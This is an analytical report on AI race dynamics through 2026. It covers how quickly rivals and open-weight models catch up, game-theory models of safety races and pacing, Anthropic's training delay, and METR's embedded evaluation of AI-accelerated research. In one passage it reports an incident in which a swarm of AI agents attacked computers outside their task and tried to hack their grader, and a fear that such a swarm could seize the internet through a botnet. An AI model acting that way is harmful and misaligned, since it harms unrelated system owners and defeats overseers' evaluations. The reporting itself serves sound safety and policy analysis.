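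So many successes within a few months suggest that o1 drew effort to an approach that several groups were nearly ready to use. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, some of DeepSeek's know-how came from those models.

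DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at $5.6 million and the extra training for R1 at about $294,000. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and earlier research, so they cannot be compared with a company's whole budget. Many investors still concluded that AI would need fewer expensive chips, and on 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The large American companies increased their spending anyway. In early February, Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion that year, and Amazon about $100 billion.

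| Demonstration | What rivals could read about the method | First comparable result from a rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | A detailed paper | Fine Art, March 2017 | 12 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A paper, but not the model or the training software | Gopher, December 2020 | 7 months |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Papers on similar models | Bard, March 2023 | Under 4 months |
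| o1, September 2024 | Very little | R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

The lags did not grow as companies became more secretive. Four cases are too few to prove much, and the first Bard was only loosely "comparable". But once a result is public, keeping the method secret seems to preserve a lead of only months over a well-equipped rival that is already working on something similar.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

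The time the best open-weight models take to match the leading companies' models is a rough measure of how quickly know-how spreads. It shrank considerably in 2024. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, open-weight models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

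Estimates of the current lag differ.

| Source | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI | An average of 4 months since January 2026 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | About 2–3.5 months in mid-2026 |

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds that open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones, which suggests a reason why estimates of the gap disagree. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not to one whose questions they have never seen, so the longer lag on private tests may be closer to the truth. The post finds the smallest gap around the release of R1 in January 2025, whereas *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which relies on a single index,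 puts it in 2026.

In December 2026, the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best models the leading companies had released. If those companies were holding back stronger models, the full gap was larger.

### Sceptical verdicts and spending

In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that making networks bigger would not make them reliable and that researchers should combine them with symbolic AI. Less than a month later Google announced a much larger language model and OpenAI a much better image generator. Marcus was right that language models would keep making up facts, but progress did not stop.

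A second wave of doubt came in November 2024, when news organisations reported that OpenAI and others were getting smaller gains from training bigger models on more text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest, told Reuters that the results of this kind of scaling had plateaued. By then OpenAI had released o1, so researchers had found another way to use more computing power before most of the public heard that gains from the first were shrinking.

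In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Salvaggio (2025) reported in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with a person's full range of intellectual abilities. 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly.

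The table lists these verdicts alongside the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

| Year | Sceptical verdict | Approximate capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Marcus's article (March) | $150 billion |
| 2023 | | $150 billion |
| 2024 | Reports of smaller gains from scaling (November) | $250 billion |
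| 2025 | Survey of AI researchers (March) | $410 billion |
| 2026 | Fall in AI shares (October to December) | $720–740 billion planned |

There is no sign that any of the first three verdicts reduced spending. The survey did not lower investment forecasts either. In September 2025, six months after it came out, analysts expected these four companies and Oracle to invest $495 billion in 2027. By October 2026 they expected $1,131 billion, according to Slok, van Steenis and colleagues (2026), in *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*, a presentation by the investment firm Apollo.

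One reason is that the doubters did not control the funding. Salvaggio points out that people who work on AGI are self-selected, since few students would train for a career pursuing a goal they thought impossible. Armstrong's corrected data on earlier predictions showed the same pattern.

Another reason is that the spending did not depend on reaching AGI, the subject of the survey's question. A company can doubt that current methods will lead to AGI and still expect to earn money from programs that write code. Licklider similarly funded AI in the 1960s without sharing Simon's timetable.

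The survey is also hard to score because respondents were judging the approaches of early 2025, which developers have kept changing. By November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which few respondents can have expected so soon, but the proof does not show whether more computing power or new methods deserve most of the credit.

### Does a sceptic's test attract the effort that defeats it?

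In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles later known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. Chollet designed them so that memorising examples would not help, because he thought AI researchers were confusing skill at particular tasks with intelligence.

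The best score in a 2020 contest was about 20%. Over the next four years, while language models grew enormously, the best score rose only to about 33%. In June 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than $1 million in prizes, and within six months the best contest score had reached about 55%. The prizes probably caused much of that jump, because they drew well over a thousand teams to a problem that few had been working on.

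However, OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, beat the contestants in the race to solve it. In December 2024 o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had paid attention to the test, since it had included some of the public puzzles in o3's training data. But it had developed reasoning models mainly for mathematics and programming, and a $1 million prize was tiny compared with its budget.

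| Version | At launch | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% in the first contest | 87.5% in December 2024 (o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | A few per cent | 54% in December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro); 85% in February 2026 (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Under 1% for the leading models | |

Models took five years to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 11 months on ARC-AGI-2. By the second version, Google and OpenAI were quoting ARC scores when they launched new models. The test had become useful for advertising, as computer chess was in the 1970s, which gave developers a reason to work on it. The models had also improved on many other tests, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from work aimed at the puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2 is a reason not to read much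 into the new test's launch scores.

Chollet thought that demonstrations could also hold a field back. In June 2024 he said that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years, because it had led companies to stop publishing their best research and had drawn nearly everyone into working on language models. He was right that companies had become more secretive. But six months later o3, which was built on a language model, beat his test, so a delay that long is hard to believe.

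### The fall in AI shares

Investors' doubts can affect research effort more directly than researchers' doubts, because AI companies increasingly need outside money. The largest companies first paid for data centres out of their own profits. *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (Veiga, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Alphabet was raising $80 billion by selling shares and Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds. A company whose share price falls by 20% has to sell 25% more shares to raise the same amount.

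AI shares slumped in June and again in July, the worst July for the technology-heavy Nasdaq index in 20 years. Subhani (2026) reported in August that they had recovered, in *Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype*. The autumn was worse, and on 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) linked the fall partly to heavy spending, in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had all spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in.

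On 5 November the Nasdaq fell another 5.5%. Nvidia lost 9.3%, and its competitor AMD 17.3%. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked the fall to the midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centres. Investors who expect fewer data centres, or more expensive loans, may sell AI shares without doubting the technology. After another drop on 4 December, the index stood at 24,187, slightly below its 5 November level, according to Xinhua.

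The companies' own plans had barely changed by the end of October. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists what four of them said they would invest in 2026.

| $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | More than 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | More than 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

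Only Microsoft made a cut, which it blamed on late deliveries from suppliers. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thought the four companies would probably invest a trillion dollars that year unless the industry agreed to slow down. The four companies would also find it hard to stop quickly, since Alphabet alone had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment and services in future years.

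These plans predate the fall of 5 November. Smaller companies are more exposed, including the "neoclouds", which borrow heavily to buy chips and rent them out. Shares in one of them, CoreWeave, which once lent EleutherAI its computers, fell by 23.6% in one week of October, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*. At least two data-centre companies postponed or shelved plans to go public. Developers delayed, withdrew or failed to get approval for at least 47 large American data-centre projects during the year, but many of the causes, such as electricity shortages, were unrelated to investors' opinions.

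*新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026) reported on 8 December that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts had cut their forecast of the neoclouds' investment up to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. They cut their forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by only 2%. They blamed high interest rates, nervous lenders and difficulties with construction and permits.

Demand for computing power still seemed strong. CoreWeave raised its guidance for the year on 10 November (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Two days later, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reported that companies renting out chips had customers lined up for years, even as analysts trimmed their spending forecasts.

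Lenders' doubts could still be self-fulfilling, as in Merton's story of the bank. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British neocloud that needs to finance a data centre in West Virginia. If Nscale cannot borrow the money or misses its deadline, Anthropic may be able to cancel, and the lenders would then seem to have been right.

It is too early to say whether the fall in share prices has reduced research effort. Spending forecasts have fallen, mostly for companies that depend on loans, but companies may not decide to spend what was forecast. The four companies that invest most normally report their results in late January and early February, along with their spending plans for the new year. If they lower their plans for 2027 and cite financing or weak returns, investors' doubts will have had an effect that researchers' doubts in 2022–25 did not. Even then, smaller data-centre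 budgets might slow sales of AI services more than research.

### Warnings as advertisement

Someone who warns that a machine could soon be powerful enough to destroy humanity is also claiming that people could soon build a very powerful machine. A listener may believe that such a machine could soon be built and ignore the warning, or believe both and decide to build it before somebody less careful does.

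In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the dangers of AI, "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few investors took the idea seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to tease a critic who wanted to stop OpenAI's work, but he was also in a position to know why he had helped found the company.

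The evidence on DeepMind supports part of the claim. Its co-founder Shane Legg commented on a blog where Yudkowsky wrote and received a prize from Yudkowsky's institute. According to a reader's comment on the forum essay *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the institute's conference in 2010. But Legg was already working on AGI and helped to popularise the term, so the same reader thought he and Yudkowsky had come from the same intellectual circle. The institute's contacts probably mattered more to DeepMind than its warnings did.

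Warnings about AI influenced OpenAI more directly. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he recommended a book on the subject by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In May he wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion. Altman's email combined the beliefs that AI was feasible, that it was dangerous and that a rival was ahead.

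The essay goes further and argues that warnings and progress reinforce each other. Warnings attract researchers and investors, and each advance brings the warnings a larger audience. Yudkowsky, for example, had been writing for many years, but he was invited to write for Time and give a TED talk only after AI had improved a great deal.

Several readers replied that profit would have been enough. One argued that if AGI is possible, market forces will eventually produce it, and that a warning is worth having even if it speeds things up slightly. Another doubted that OpenAI had been pivotal, given what others would have done in its place. A third compared blaming Yudkowsky to blaming Einstein's theory of relativity for Hiroshima.

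The argument from profit is convincing for the years since ChatGPT. It is weaker for 2010, when hardly any investor expected to make money from AGI and DeepMind had to find one willing to invest anyway. Google, Facebook and Baidu all expanded their AI research for commercial reasons soon after the 2012 ImageNet contest, so large language models would surely have come eventually. Cottier estimates that another group would have made GPT-3's discovery about six months later, but the estimate is based on the field as it was in 2020, including DeepMind, so it does not show that OpenAI mattered little. If neither company had existed, the delay might have been longer, perhaps by a few years, though nobody has measured it.

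The essay gives no count of researchers or investors who joined because of a warning, and it leaves out people whom the warnings deterred or led into safety research. Altman's remark and his email are good evidence about one decision, but not about whether warnings have increased or reduced effort overall.

Promises may attract more money than warnings. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that the promise of AGI is unusually durable because nobody has defined AGI clearly and its supporters place its greatest benefits in the distant future. Investors cannot check such a promise, so it can attract money for much longer than a promise about a specific product. Everyone can see when a developer of insulin fails, but a company that promises AGI can change the definition or the date. Belsunces Gonçalves counts warnings of extinction among the uncertainties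 that sustain the excitement.

The argument is based on public statements by AI leaders and investors, and Belsunces Gonçalves does not measure whether those statements affected investment. It explains well why a vague goal can survive disappointments, as AI did after the 1970s and 1980s, but less well why investors sold Nvidia's shares after seeing R1, or Amazon's after seeing its cash flow. Those investors were evidently responding to evidence, even if it concerned the cost of the next data centre rather than the arrival of AGI.

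## Attempts to slow an AI race, 2013–2026

In the standard economic models of research races, the worst outcome for a lab is losing its money. Some newer models add a disaster that rushing makes more likely and that ruins every competitor, including the winner. In some of these, competitors are safer when they know more about each other, and in others they are not. This matters for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

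### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

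A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams to a losing team, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

If there are two teams, the enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2, both teams choose complete safety when neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cut its safety level to 90% would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%, but a tenth of its wins would be disasters, so its chance of winning safely would fall to 49%.

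If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions to have a chance of winning. A team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 50%. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. A leader that is only 0.3 ahead lowers its safety level to 30%, because with more precautions it could lose to a rival that took none.

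The table applies their formulas to this case and two others.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little (last row). More teams usually mean more danger. An exception can occur when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the best of many teams is then probably strong enough to win without skimping on safety.

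Armstrong and colleagues assumed that teams choose their precautions once and at the same time, so no team in their model can slow down, let its rivals see this and wait for a response.

### When firms can see each other stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is hard. Fudenberg also co-wrote the 1983 model in which a lab that starts slightly behind drops out.

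In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. Disaster can strike only while at least one firm is still advancing, and it ends both firms' profits for good.

Suppose each firm advances one level a year, and the proportional gain in its profit from a year's progress is

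0.20 − 0.02 × its own level + 0.01 × its rival's level.

The hazard rate for a disaster is 0.10 a year. A firm should continue as long as the gain is above 0.10, since advancing scales up all its future profits and a disaster destroys them all. A monopolist, whose rival stays at level 0, stops at level 5. When two firms are both at level *t*, the gain is 0.20 − 0.01*t*, which falls to 0.10 at level 10.

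Neither firm goes past level 10 if each can see what the other is doing. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice. The rival's gain would be only 0.08 by the time it reached level 11, so it stops too. Competition therefore advances the technology to between level 5 and level 10. The firms may stop together at 10 or at different levels below it. If one stopped at level 4, the other would continue to level 7.

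Even level 5 is dangerous, because a monopolist takes five years to reach it and the chance of a disaster in that time is 39%. The chance rises to 63% over the ten years it takes to reach level 10. The firms accept these risks because they consider only their own profits.

A firm may also learn late that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger. If the delay is long enough, neither firm may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. If the delay is short, both firms stop, and on average they pass the old limit by an amount proportional to the delay.

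Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. In their main example, disaster comes after an average of one year of racing, if one unit of time in the model is a year. The table shows what their formulas imply for this example when news of a stop takes an average of two years to arrive.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What two rational firms do |
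|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Race until disaster |
| About 9–17% | Either both stop at once or both race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | May still race, but less often as trust rises (at most 4% of the time when the chance is 50%) |

The required trust is low because the danger in this example is extreme. Faster news that a rival has stopped does not always make it easier for the firms to stop. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, they can agree to stop at the same moment when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they cannot, because each would rather keep going until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. When it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival would soon follow.

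These results are consistent with those of Armstrong and colleagues because the two models are about different kinds of information. A firm has reason to hurry when it knows a rival is close behind, but reason to stop when it sees that the rival has stopped. The limit on the race also requires that stopping be permanent and end the danger. If the danger persisted after both firms stopped, they would have reason to stop only if the risk was still rising, however high it already was.

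### Hidden progress

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and resume. In the model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no risk as long as the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level safety research has reached.

Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by about 20%, a year of its rival's progress lowers it by about 10%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

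- **Hazard rate below 5% a year:** both firms race. Compared with pacing, racing gives each an extra half-year of progress a year, worth a net 5% in profit growth, which outweighs the risk.
- **Between 5% and 10%:** both firms would be better off pacing, but each does what it expects the other to do.
- **Above 10%:** racing throughout is no longer an equilibrium. A leader that slows down alone gives up about 10% a year in profit growth but avoids a larger risk.

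If safety research sped up to three-quarters of full speed, both boundaries would fall by half, so firms would pace at lower levels of risk.

The middle case resembles the ten labs in the first section, where expectations could be self-fulfilling, and it is also where secrecy does the most harm. If each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, a firm can race in secret and build up a lead before its rival notices. With a hazard rate of 6% and a discount rate of 15% a year, firms can sustain pacing when progress stays hidden for up to about two years, in which time a cheating firm would gain a year's lead. If progress stays hidden for longer, a firm benefits from cheating even though its rival will race once it finds out.

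Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could solve this problem by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal research. Their example is METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems. Their model assumes that a hidden system does no harm until its developer deploys it. If internal systems are dangerous too, secrecy is worse than the model implies.

### From a pause to pacing

The first widely publicised proposal to slow the AI race was an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, published it in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading company announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter,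 founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thought in September 2026 that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He argued that models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about research on models, but a pause could also have given governments time to write laws and build ways of checking what companies were doing. According to the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, which Amodei signed, the world still lacks the tools to pace AI.

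The 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By mid-September it had 1,386. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

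They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which may explain why so many people at competing companies could sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In the middle case of the September model, such knowledge could change what firms do, because each will pace only if it expects the others to. But a statement without commitments gives them little reason to expect this.

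Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

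He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The second may need government help because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. The American computer companies that pooled their research in the 1980s faced a similar problem until Congress reduced the risk of antitrust prosecution.

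### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei followed the essay with a second part on 30 November. It also called for regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including outside testing and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

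Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from improving capabilities to projects such as alignment.

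Six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. A delay at one company also may not slow the whole field, because its rivals can keep training. Moving staff from capabilities to alignment research may help too.

A short delay could matter more if rivals responded to it. In one example in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns only 1.5% less than one that never slows. But the delay achieves little unless the rival slows down as well. No other company had announced a matching delay by early December.

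Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who lead other AI companies, voiced support for pacing soon after Amodei's first essay, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Voicing support is easy, however, so Anthropic cannot tell from it whether any of their companies would slow down.

A speed limit would also require companies to agree on how to measure capability. If the limit were based on a single test, they could still race on capabilities the test didn't measure. Combining several tests would make the limit harder to evade but would give the companies more to disagree about.

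### Does pacing serve business interests?

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. A rule requiring expensive safety tests, for example, is easier for Anthropic to follow than for a new company. If all companies must slow down together, the leaders also keep their lead. Amodei himself presented it as a benefit of coordinated pacing that developers would not have to give up a commercial advantage.

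The models support part of the charge, since the firms in them that choose to pace do so because it is more profitable than racing towards a disaster. But an agreement can raise profits and reduce danger at once, so a business motive does not show that the danger is invented. The models leave out customers, who might pay more or wait longer for better medicine, and everyone else a disaster would harm.

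It is more useful to ask what a company would give up under its own proposal. Anthropic delayed a model, moved staff and let in evaluators before anyone required it to. These sacrifices may be small, since, as Rojas points out, the delay did not affect the models Anthropic already offers. It would be harder to explain a rule as protection for incumbents if newcomers and independent safety researchers helped write it and it bound the leading companies first.

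### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's work at Anthropic gave an early view of what embedded evaluators could find. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Anthropic did not pay them but let them use its models for free.

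METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

| Evidence | Estimated speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined index of tests | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
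| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other developers' models.

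Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration becomes much clearer when the data include models Anthropic was still using only internally, so public models alone would have given a weaker warning. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) This gap between internal and visible progress makes pacing fragile in the September model.

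Faster research is a reason for pacing because it leaves less time to notice problems and respond. At twice the speed, three months of hidden work produces as much progress as six months did before. Safety research may speed up too, but unless it keeps up, capability moves further ahead of it each month. METR's finding does not show that the acceleration will continue. That depends partly on whether shortages of computing power or good experiments slow research.

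Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version called it plausible that the company had already exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

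### The withheld evidence

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

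Anthropic's reason is somewhat persuasive. OpenAI revealed very little about how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model about four months later. Details of which experiments worked could help rivals much more than an announcement does. Fermi made a similar choice in 1940, when he withheld a measurement that might have helped Germany build a reactor.

However, Anthropic would also have a commercial reason to withhold the same details, and outsiders cannot tell from a redacted page which motive mattered more. Rivals already know that AI can speed up AI research, since OpenAI has published its own results. The announcement that Anthropic's progress has doubled may itself pressure them to hurry.

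The public also needs some of the redacted evidence to judge whether pacing is urgent. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether research will keep accelerating. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might interpret it differently, but they don't have access to it.

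Secrecy is easier to justify for methods, such as a training technique that a rival could copy, than for measurements of how fast progress is going, how much of it comes from AI and what might slow it down. These measurements would help rivals somewhat, for example by showing them where to invest, but governments and other companies would need them to verify that anyone was pacing. Anthropic let METR publish its estimate that progress had roughly doubled, so the company evidently thinks some measurements are safe to share.

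Evidence too sensitive to publish could still go to people who do not build AI. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of METR's access, but he supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full report. Officials could then examine the bottlenecks without revealing them to Anthropic's competitors, as long as nobody leaked the details. The risk of helping other developers is a good reason to show the evidence to only a few officials and store it securely, but not to withhold it from all officials.
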